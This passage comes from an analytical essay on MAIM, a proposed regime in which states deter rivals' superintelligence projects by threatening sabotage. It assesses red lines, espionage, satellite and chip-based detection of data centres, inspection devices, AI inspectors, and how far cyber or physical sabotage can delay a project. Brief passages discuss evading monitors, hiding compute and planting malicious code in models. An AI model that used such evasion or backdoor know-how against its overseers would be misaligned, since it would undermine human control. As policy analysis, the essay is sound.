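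That is a different aim from MAIM's. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". They want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers, so that those data centres can keep running. They expect the resulting wealth to make leaders more interested in cooperation. Eventually, they would allow a slow recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared. If states instead stop the build-up of computing power, much of that wealth arrives later or not at all, and restraint becomes less attractive. This makes it harder to meet Abecassis's own sixth condition, that the threatened loss must outweigh the possible gain.

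Governments may also be less willing to enforce an early line. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing its own successors, disruption would "clearly be warranted". Few governments would be as sure about bombing a half-built data centre that might only ever run chatbots. An earlier line makes violations easier to detect, but it also makes it harder to claim that an attack is self-defence.

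Whether the delay is justified depends largely on how dangerous one thinks ordinary AI progress is. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so for them delay is much of the purpose. Someone who expects careful developers to keep control would see the same delay as a large and mostly unnecessary sacrifice.

### How MAIM's defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about timing by saying that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They attribute to Abecassis the view that it could take days to weeks, but he gives no figure in his essay and says only that others find a very fast recursion plausible. Delaney also thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the process took months to years. A leap in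 ability would surprise him, given how steady progress has been.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the line comes too late, but it makes the problem of gradual progress worse. A recursion that took two years would give a rival more time but fewer clear signs. The rival would also have to determine when automated research began, and arguments about the date would use up some of the extra time. Someone using the 2026 figures could choose February, June or September, or decide that it hadn't begun.

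Hendrycks and Khoja's more important reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. They also note that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain behaviour. They accept, however, that a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone.

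In a similar example from Delaney, Russia is deterred to some extent even though it is unclear what one of its jets or drones would have to do in NATO airspace before a member state shot it down. Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever respond. Likewise, the United States might hold back from an all-out race even if it didn't know what would provoke China.

A vague threat can make a state more cautious, and the airspace example is persuasive on that point. But the vagueness there is mostly about the response. The border is precise, radar can show when an aircraft has crossed it, and both sides have learned from past incidents what usually happens. With a recursion, the forbidden act is vague too, and the other side may not see it. The American threat over cyberattacks, like the airspace case, concerns an act that is easier to detect, because a country notices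 when its power grid fails.

In the airspace example, a vague threat can deter Russia from serious aggression while it continues to test NATO with smaller incursions. NATO can tolerate these because one more drone does not change the balance of power. In AI development, however, a long series of tolerated steps could be how a state reaches a decisive advantage. Strategic ambiguity might therefore discourage an open dash for superintelligence but do little to prevent a gradual approach. The comparison with law has a related weakness. People learn what "reasonable" means from court decisions, but no court can tell the United States and China whether a research programme has gone too far.

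Vague threats can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project.

If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would use mild sabotage as a warning, and Delaney agrees that escalation can communicate a message. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate, rather than with nuclear strikes on American power stations.

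But cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between the two countries, as Delaney himself observes, so one more might not stand out. Training runs also often go wrong for unknown reasons. Hendrycks and his co-authors even count this as an advantage because it gives attackers cover, but it would also hide an attack meant as a warning. Even an obvious attack might not show what had provoked it. If someone had sabotaged OpenAI in September 2026, the company would not have known whether the attacker objected to its research intern, Astra's hacking abilities or the size of its data centres, so the attacker would still have had to state its red line in words.

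Hendrycks and Khoja's last reply comes closest to accepting Abecassis's proposal. They write that even if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections and other transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. They think deterrence would lead to these measures, because fear of sabotage would give states the strong reason they need to open their laboratories to rivals.

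Abecassis calls this reasoning circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it gets those inspections by threatening to respond when the line is crossed. He thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, which would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage instead and let formal inspections develop later. That could work if spies can see enough to make the first threats believable, but a recursion is one of the hardest things to recognise from outside.

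A line based on large construction projects makes the circle easier to break. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, so a state could threaten a response to a new one without first being allowed inside. It could then offer to tolerate the data centre if inspectors were let in. States would begin with crude limits on what they can already see, and relax them as inspections made finer distinctions possible. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the opposite order, starting with a line at a recursion and moving to earlier lines once states can check them. Their order lets everyone keep the benefits of AI for longer, but it leaves the least reliable line in force during the years when states know least about each other's projects.

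## How rivals would see each other's progress

Abecassis aims his charge of circularity at one sentence in the original proposal. There, Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can use the threat of sabotage to make its rivals accept inspections and other forms of transparency. Set out in full, the argument in his MIRI essay has four steps:

1. A state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project if the project crosses a red line.
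2. The rival takes the threat seriously only if it expects the state to notice the crossing.
3. The state cannot observe MAIM's main red line, an intelligence recursion, without inspections or something like them.
4. The state gets its inspections by threatening sabotage.

So the state needs inspections before it can make the threat of sabotage that is supposed to secure them. The argument is valid, so anyone defending MAIM has to reject one of its premises.

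Abecassis considers whether the state could instead threaten harmless AI projects, or assets that have nothing to do with AI, unless the rival lets inspectors in. For instance, China might threaten to disrupt American ports until Washington opens its data centres. The trigger would then be a refusal, which anyone can observe.

He does not recommend this. He calls it apparently unprecedented and notes that states have good reason to resist blackmail, although a would-be deterrer might have no better option short of war. Inspections won this way would also need very close scrutiny, since a government forced to accept them has every reason to mislead the inspectors. The threat would be one of punishment, which tends to escalate more easily than denial, and the threatened country might not be doing anything dangerous.

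Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this position when they discuss a rival that hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency, even after mild sabotage. They think other states would then have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state can have innocent reasons to keep inspectors out. In *Proving the Negative*, a commentary on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) recalls the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections, which also gave each side a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The talks failed, and the treaty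 that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

An agreement on AI could end up the same way, with limits on what satellites can see and nothing on the research inside.

Daley also describes a route to monitoring without threats. The United States and China might both want warning of sudden advances, and agree to declare any training run above a certain size. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories, and request access to a site if something looked wrong. This would restrict the two countries less than a limit on capabilities, because both could keep developing AI. But it works only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, because otherwise the leader would have no reason to take part. MAIM was designed for a situation in which countries fear that a lead could be decisive, which is when their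 consent would be hardest to get.

### What spies can find out

Hendrycks and Khoja would reject the third step, that a state can't see a rival's recursion without inspections. They would rely on espionage at first, since most laboratories are poorly protected, and add agreed verification later. If spies can see enough, states can start threatening sabotage before any inspections are in place.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) offers some support for this. It grades the technological readiness of about three dozen measures for controlling AI and gives espionage the top grade. But that grade means only that there is no technological obstacle to using espionage, and a government that used it could still learn too little.

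*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that this is likely. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold worries most that spies would concentrate on chips, computing power and data centres, and miss advances in algorithms, model designs and the efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after developing it for far less than American frontier models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

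The DeepSeek case is limited evidence about how well rivals would see each other's progress. Officials can be surprised by things their agencies knew, and agencies might watch a suspected superintelligence project more closely than they watched DeepSeek. But the case does show that a significant advance can come from somewhere few people were watching.

Arnold also worries about false alarms. China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead.

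Through espionage, China might learn more about American progress than the United States learns about China's. Arnold thinks China has the easier task because the United States is an open society with at least a dozen frontier developers, many of which have loose security. Chinese companies, by contrast, have close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies release openly, but these show only what a company has finished and chosen to publish.

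MAIM would probably make spying harder as well. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laboratories are easy to penetrate now partly because better security would slow them down. If a foreign government announced that it would attack projects based on its spies' reports, laboratories would have a much stronger reason to look for the spies. Arnold expects intensive counterespionage, and disinformation that makes a country's progress look slower than it is. A state that issues a warning based on a secret source may also lose the source, because its rival will try to find out how it knew.

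A defender of MAIM could reply that a threat needs only a reasonable chance of detection. Let d be the chance that spies recognise a recursion in time, and s the chance that sabotage then stops it. The project survives with probability

1 − ds

If spies caught half of all recursions, a project would still have a 50% chance of surviving even if sabotage always worked. Those odds might deter a cautious government. But a government that valued superintelligence at a hundred times the cost of the project, and had nothing else to lose, would go ahead unless the project's chance of survival was below 1%. The chance of detection (d) and the chance that sabotage works (s) would both have to be above 99%. Espionage can usefully give a state grounds to ask for inspections, but it is unlikely to detect recursions that reliably.

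### How secure a laboratory should be

Relying on spies creates a further problem, because Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher point out that mutual threats of sabotage largely require an intermediate level of security, at which non-state groups cannot steal from the main projects but rival states can still watch and disrupt them. They leave open whether security will settle at that level.

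Hendrycks prefers laboratories that are secure against terrorists but not against superpowers. This is possible in principle, since a major intelligence service has far more money, time and recruits than a terrorist group. The preference also fits the proposal's advice against hardening AI projects.

A company cannot easily design security that a Chinese ministry can breach but a skilled criminal gang cannot, particularly when it doesn't know what either can do. The gap between their abilities may also shrink. If AI makes hacking easier, criminals will be able to carry out attacks that only large states can manage today, and a company will need security nearly strong enough to stop a superpower just to keep criminals out.

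A spy with enough access to judge whether AI systems are running the research may well be able to copy the methods or the model itself, and Arnold notes how little separates monitoring a rival from stealing from it. Under MAIM, theft would narrow the gap between the two countries and so reduce the thief's fear of being dominated. But it would also give a dangerous system to another organisation that might lose control of it or let it leak to terrorists.

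Agreed monitoring would make it easier for rivals to see each other's progress, since even a laboratory that shut out every hacker could admit inspectors. But strong computer security would still block the mild cyberattacks at the bottom of the escalation ladder, leaving a rival with only physical attacks. Barnett and Scher recognise this problem and ask whether states could coordinate in setting up their means of sabotage. They also ask what an acceptable version of putting bombs under each other's data centres would look like.

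### Finding the data centres

Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to measures that face no technological hurdle, a medium grade to those that need significant effort, and a low grade to those that lack even a working prototype. This is how they graded the main ways of monitoring a rival in July 2025:

| What a rival wants to know | High readiness | Medium or low readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections | Gathering chips in declared data centres (medium); location checks built into chips (low) |
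| What the chips are doing | Ongoing monitoring of data centres; controls applied to a whole data centre | Monitoring through chip hardware (low) or software (low) |
| What the developers are doing | Espionage; whistleblowers; compulsory reports on capabilities | Auditors inside the company (medium); AI auditors (low) |

The grades do not cover how small a project each measure could find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) address that question in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They give the size of data centres in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts.

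A state can use satellites to look for rivals' data centres without asking anyone's permission. Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or very large chillers. Cooling towers are distinctive because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment on the outside.

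In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Aircraft could supplement satellites. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed its members to fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. An aircraft can take far more detailed pictures and photograph a building from the side. But its pictures still show only the outside, and the host can close its airspace whenever relations worsen.

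Electricity records can also help a rival find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. The rival would usually need the local utility's help to see the records. Other businesses also have flat demand, such as cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres at the 10-megawatt level at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and inspectors could plausibly visit them all. At 0.1 megawatts, there are tens of thousands of data centres, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings large enough to use that much power.

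All of this assumes that no state is trying to hide its sites. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a cluster at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Counting chips can limit how large a hidden site could be, even if nobody finds it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% of the total to particular facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is an upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster, but it is far too high to reassure a nervous government.

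New chips are much easier to follow. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the essential lithography machines. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to the building where a company installs it. But a shipping record shows only where a chip went first, and someone could move it later. Location checks built into the chip would help, but they are among the measures with a low grade.

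Such records are more useful the earlier they start, because inspectors must later find every chip that left the factory untracked. Barnett and Scher suggest that a secret data centre would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips tomorrow. Barnett and colleagues also warn that delay makes tracking harder.

These limits affect where states can draw a red line. States can use satellites to enforce a ban on undeclared data centres as long as a dangerous project needs well over 10,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose it needs 100,000 today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, as a commenter on Delaney's review estimated. The project would fall below the satellite threshold in about two years, and below 1,000 chips about two years after that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*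 (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s, a threshold nobody could enforce from outside because it is roughly 600 times smaller than what satellites reliably find.

### Looking inside

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count its chips and compare the total with shipping records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, describes such visits as possible today, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also outlines a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level combines inspections at short notice, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and constant monitoring designed to detect deception. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

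That seems to conflict with the July 2025 paper's high grade for ongoing monitoring. But rivals threatening to sabotage each other would need more than cameras and inspectors in a data centre. They would need to establish what the chips have computed while the host is trying to mislead them. An inspector in a server hall can't see whether the servers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model, though power use, heat and network traffic offer some clues.

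A more ambitious method comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They propose a device that sits on every data line between a data centre and the outside world, and it would work as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data contained.
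2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The company has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared computations and checks that the results agree.

The company can watch the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else leaks to the inspectors. The device also removes details such as the timing of messages, in which the company could hide information. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

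Random checks make this practical. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them, they catch at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of catching a company that had falsified one record in a thousand, no matter how much data passed through.

The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of secret computations from leaving through the monitored lines, but they acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the computations. That is a serious gap for MAIM, because AI systems could design their successors entirely inside the building. Inspectors might notice when the data centre's answers to customers no longer matched those of the declared model, but by then the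 successor would exist. The researchers plan to describe additional taps on the connections between the chips, which would capture more of the computation. Their work does not cover undeclared data centres or whether a declared computation breaks the rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues would have AI inspectors answer that last question. An AI system would examine a rival's project from within and report only whether it complied. Daley argues that every gain in assurance can expose something valuable, and that better AI analysis makes this worse because an inspector with better tools can infer more from the same records. Limiting the report to yes or no would protect the host from much of this exposure, since little information would leave the project.

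It would also give the other side very little to act on. Suppose inspectors check 500 data centres, one of which is cheating, and the AI system catches every cheat but wrongly accuses 1% of the honest sites. The system would raise about six alarms, of which about five would be false. No sensible government would launch an attack because of one of these alarms. The government would ask for details, and the host would have to either reveal its secrets or leave the accusation unanswered.

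Both governments would also have to trust the AI inspector. Each would suspect the other of having trained it to overlook something, and whoever made its hardware could have tampered with the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique can show that a capable adversary has left a chip untouched. They designed their device to avoid that problem, but an AI inspector could not avoid it as easily.

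No such inspector exists yet. The July 2025 paper gives automated auditors its lowest grade, and Arnold objects that MAIM should not depend on tools that might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on verification promising. The 2026 proposals partly support this view, since inspectors could learn a good deal about a declared data centre without seeing its secrets. But they would first need to be invited in, the difficulty Abecassis identified.

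### Proving that a model is gone

States might also need to verify that a rival has deleted an AI system that can automate research. Barnett and Scher say only that this "appears difficult".

Inspectors who watch a company erase a model can't tell whether another copy exists, whereas when a navy scrapped a battleship in the 1920s, other navies could count the ships that remained. A model is a file, and copying it leaves no mark on the original. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

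*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) faces the same problem with a smaller task, the removal of particular training data from a language model. Its method can document that an operator has removed records from one store, but not that they are gone from backups, caches or checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers save during training. And no one can prove from the finished model's parameters that it never processed the data. Similarly, if a laboratory goes back to a weaker model, showing that model to inspectors doesn't prove that the laboratory has destroyed the stronger one. The laboratory would also have to account for the stronger model's checkpoints, since one from late in training could be almost as dangerous as the final version.

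An alternative is to keep the model and remove its dangerous knowledge. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that this is one to five years away and call current techniques insufficient. It may never work for advanced systems, because dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. Inspectors could rerun part of the computation to check that a developer had carried out the procedure, but the developer might have copied the model beforehand.

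The remaining option is to control the chips that a hidden copy of a model would need to run on. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a state could keep a copy and a thousand undeclared chips at a site well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. A whistleblower might be the best hope of finding the copy, since somebody had to make it, but a site that small would employ few people who could report it.

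## Whether sabotage can stop a project

Finding a rival's project helps a state only if the state can then act against it. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, argues that a state could disable a dangerous project if it detected the project in time. Several critics think the state could only slow the project down.

Barnett and Scher list three nuclear programmes that other states sabotaged: Nazi Germany's, Iran's and North Korea's. North Korea built its weapons anyway. Germany surrendered before it had a bomb, so the Allies needed only a delay. A delay can therefore be enough if something else ends the danger in the meantime, which under MAIM would have to be an agreement.

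### How a project recovers

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis considers an attack on the training run. Developers track a model's performance closely as it trains, so they would probably notice interference well before the end. They also save copies of the model along the way and can return to the last good one. They would then lose the work done since that copy, plus the time it takes to find the fault. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, expects cyberattacks to delay a project by days to weeks.

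An attacker could instead try to destroy the hardware. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He expects AI hardware to be harder to attack this way, because the chips are of different makes and belong to different organisations at different sites. An operator who noticed the attack could also stop it from spreading by switching off the power.

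Losing 11% of its chips would not delay a developer for long. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). A developer whose stock of chips grew at that rate would make up the loss in about a month. The loss could slow training by more than 11% in the meantime, though, because the chips in a training run work together and engineers might have to stop the whole run to rearrange it.

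Small delays add up slowly. Sabotage that delayed a project by two weeks in every thirteen-week quarter would slow it by about 15%, so work that should have taken two years would take a little over four months longer. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. At two weeks a quarter, a six-month delay would take thirteen successful attacks over more than three years.

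More generally, if each attack costs *d* weeks and the saboteur can manage one every *r* weeks, the project runs at this fraction of its normal speed:

1 − d/r

Sabotage stops a project only if each attack delays it by at least as long as the time between attacks. The saboteur would need either to attack almost continuously or to find attacks that each delay it by months.

Abecassis has seen something similar in tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies in an imagined AI race. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. In what he calls a limited sample, he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. The results also depend on what the organisers assume an attack can do, so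 the exercises are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

### Large and visible targets

Hendrycks and Khoja expect sabotage to do more damage, because frontier projects are very exposed and protecting them would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research. They add that the threat alone uses up some of that time and money, because a government that takes it seriously has to pay for protection even if nobody carries it out.

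The 2026 war in the Gulf gives some evidence about physical attacks. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The disruption was local and limited. Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data centre matters little, but an academic told AP that losing several in the same area could leave too little capacity.

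More than six months after the strikes, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times. These outages lasted longer than Delaney's six months, but the company told its customers to move to other regions and kept operating.

An attack on data centres would probably disrupt a frontier AI project more than Iran's attack disrupted Amazon. Amazon can move a bank's website to any of dozens of regions, whereas a developer training its largest model may have only one or two sites big enough. AI data centres are also larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. But if the developer kept saved copies of the model elsewhere, it could continue training on a smaller cluster.

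Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a giant complex planned in the Emirates, though the report does not establish that the strikes were the reason. In response to the threat, officials there have suggested building data centres underground. That would be expensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but it is also the kind of hardening that states are supposed to avoid under MAIM.

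Blocking the supply of chips would slow a rival much more than occasional cyberattacks would. *From AGI to ASI* breaks AI growth into three parts: computing power per dollar, which grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware, by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency, by 3. Together they multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. A complete blockade would remove the first two parts, since both depend on buying new chips, and leave growth of 3 times a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, progress would slow by a little over half. It might slow further, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, but the developer would still have every chip it had already installed.

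A saboteur might also spoil the result without stopping the work. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or simply claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes, the only uses that could give it a decisive advantage. Bluffing would take China little effort, but it would be hard to keep up, because American engineers could look for the code and their government would learn to discount unproven claims.

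At the extreme, Delaney thinks a few nuclear detonations high above the United States could set its AI development back by years. Most of the measures that would delay a project by months or years are thus ones a government could not deny or pass off as an accident. A state that wants to avoid open conflict is largely limited to delaying its rival by weeks.

### The race against breakout time

Even a strong attack has to come in time. Barnett and Scher say a regime is stable only if rivals can detect a secret project and respond to it within the breakout time. To meet this condition, the response has to stop the project, since an attack that delays it by two weeks gives rivals only that much more time.

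Breakout time shrinks as algorithms improve. Consider a state that keeps a hidden cluster with a tenth of the computing power of today's largest training projects. At first it can't train a model as good as the best ones. But each year a developer needs less computing power to reach the same level, and eventually the hidden cluster has enough. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the cluster is *n* times smaller than the frontier, this takes

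ln n / ln g

years. The answer depends heavily on *g*, and researchers disagree about it.

The usual figure is 3, which Scher and Thiergart used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. It comes from a 2024 paper that studied models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Some more recent estimates are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites one estimate of about 3 and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4.

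Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability a developer gains from more computing power alone. The gain was 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing power. At a fixed amount of computing power, the best models improved by 0.297 units a year, so the requirement fell each year by a factor of

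exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is fragile because it rests on only three families of models. Their results ranged from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each level of capability, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less computing power than any before them, and measured how fast the requirement fell. The median across levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about 60. He treated both numbers with caution, and his overall estimate for the following year was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

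Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, thought Scher's method was unreliable because its results varied so much. Across the levels in Scher's main results, the yearly fall ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Shah also suspected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But he agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for this kind of progress.

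The table shows what each rate means for the hidden cluster. The last column is for a rival that needs a year in total, for example nine months to find the cluster, two to decide and one to stop it.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Source of the rate | Time to match today's frontier | Rival's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The 2024 paper | 2.1 years | 13 months to spare |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 3 months to spare |
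| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 2 months too late |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 5 months too late |

The same rival would succeed comfortably at the lowest rate and fail at the two highest. The range of 6 to 16 seems most reasonable for planning, since even Shah considers 3 too low and the figure of 60 depends on subjective weights. That range gives a breakout time of roughly 10 to 15 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, which is a reason not to rely much on any of these numbers.

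The calculation assumes that the hidden cluster stays the same size and keeps the same chips, that its operators learn of new methods as quickly as everyone else, and that they train for as long as the frontier developers did. It doesn't include the training time itself. A state could finish sooner by starting earlier and training for longer. If the frontier run took three months and requirements fell threefold a year, the state could start after eleven months, train for another eleven, and finish after about 1.8 years instead of 2.3. A cluster with a hundredth of the frontier's computing power takes only twice as long as one with a tenth.

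"Today's frontier" is also a fixed target, while the real frontier moves. If open development continued at the pace given in *From AGI to ASI*, the hidden cluster would match today's best models after 2.1 years, but it would then have less than a hundredth of the computing power of the newest projects. A small secret project is therefore unlikely to endanger the leader much in an open race. But if the threat of sabotage holds everyone else at today's level, the secret project catches up and can then overtake them.

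A project would probably take longer to overtake the best existing models than to catch up with them. Scher makes this distinction in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A follower knows that a capability is possible and can train its model on a stronger model's output. A project that goes beyond the best existing models has neither advantage. The table is therefore a fair guide to when a hidden cluster could reproduce the systems of 2026, but a poor guide to how soon it could reach superintelligence. Still, a model that matched those systems could do a good deal of AI research, which would help its owners go beyond them.

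### Buying more time

Barnett and Scher consider lengthening breakout times by dismantling data centres, going back to weaker AI systems, and controlling algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get more from the same chips.

The formula for the hidden cluster also shows how much delay dismantling chips would cause. If states scrapped nine tenths of all their AI chips, a state that broke the agreement would start with a tenth of its former computing power. If better algorithms cut the computing power required threefold a year, they would take an extra 2.1 years to make up the difference. If they cut it 60-fold a year, the delay would be less than seven months. The state could also rebuild, but that would take time and a rival might see the construction. Scrapping nine tenths of the remaining chips would add the same delay again, but would leave only a hundredth of the original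 computing power for hospitals, companies and universities.

Going back to weaker AI systems leaves a cheating state further from superintelligence. It might also slow that state's progress, because nobody could train a small model on the output of a stronger one that had been deleted. But it is difficult to prove that the stronger models are gone, and deleting models can't work for those that developers have already released for anyone to download.

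Keeping methods secret would reduce *g* for the hidden project. If secrecy cut *g* from 16 to 3, the cluster would need 25 months to match the frontier instead of 10. Barnett and Scher raise this only as a question for research, and the methods would probably be hard to keep secret. Researchers move between companies and countries and take what they know with them. Epoch AI's article suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, in which case laboratories would have to guard their data as well. MAIM also relies on rivals being able to spy on each other's laboratories, and a successful spy would find the methods too.

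States could both limit a hidden project's chips and slow its algorithmic progress. Each measure makes the other more effective, because the time gained from dismantling data centres depends on how fast algorithms improve. A government that can't control the spread of methods will gain much less time by destroying its data centres.

### When the methods run out

Sabotage may also become less effective as states use it more. An attack often reveals the weakness it exploited, and the victim then repairs it. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods could fall to zero as each side strengthens its defences and uses up its methods.

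If each attack costs the project a fraction *q* of what the previous one did, even an endless series of attacks causes only a limited delay. With a first delay of *d*, the total is

d / (1 − q)

Suppose the first attack delays a project by two weeks and each later attack causes 20% less delay than the one before. The total delay would never exceed ten weeks. This assumes that the attacker finds no new weaknesses, but developers keep changing their software and hardware, and new systems have new weaknesses, so the delays might not shrink so regularly. Nobody knows whether attackers would find weaknesses faster than defenders repaired them.

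MAIM's escalation ladder begins with mild attacks as warnings, but a state that uses a good method for a warning may not have it later, when it needs to stop a project. If the state saves its best methods for an emergency, its warnings will be weaker, and the developer may meanwhile fix the flaws those methods depend on. Barnett and Scher also doubt that slow-moving governments would have suitable methods ready.

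In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field). They consider deterrence as one alternative. They expect frontier projects to improve their security as the stakes rise, perhaps by using large numbers of AI systems to find and fix software flaws. AI could also improve surveillance around a site, which would make covert physical sabotage harder. If projects could resist everything short of missiles, a rival could deter them only by threatening a missile strike.

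They call that situation dangerously unstable. A government might wrongly believe that its opponent was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent had begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, it might fire on the data centre and risk a nuclear war. The danger arises if even one worried state cannot use milder methods, or if those methods would do too little damage to a project it particularly fears, even when other projects are less well protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely had a severe, targeted effect, even in wars involving the states best at them, which fits Nesov's guess of days to weeks.

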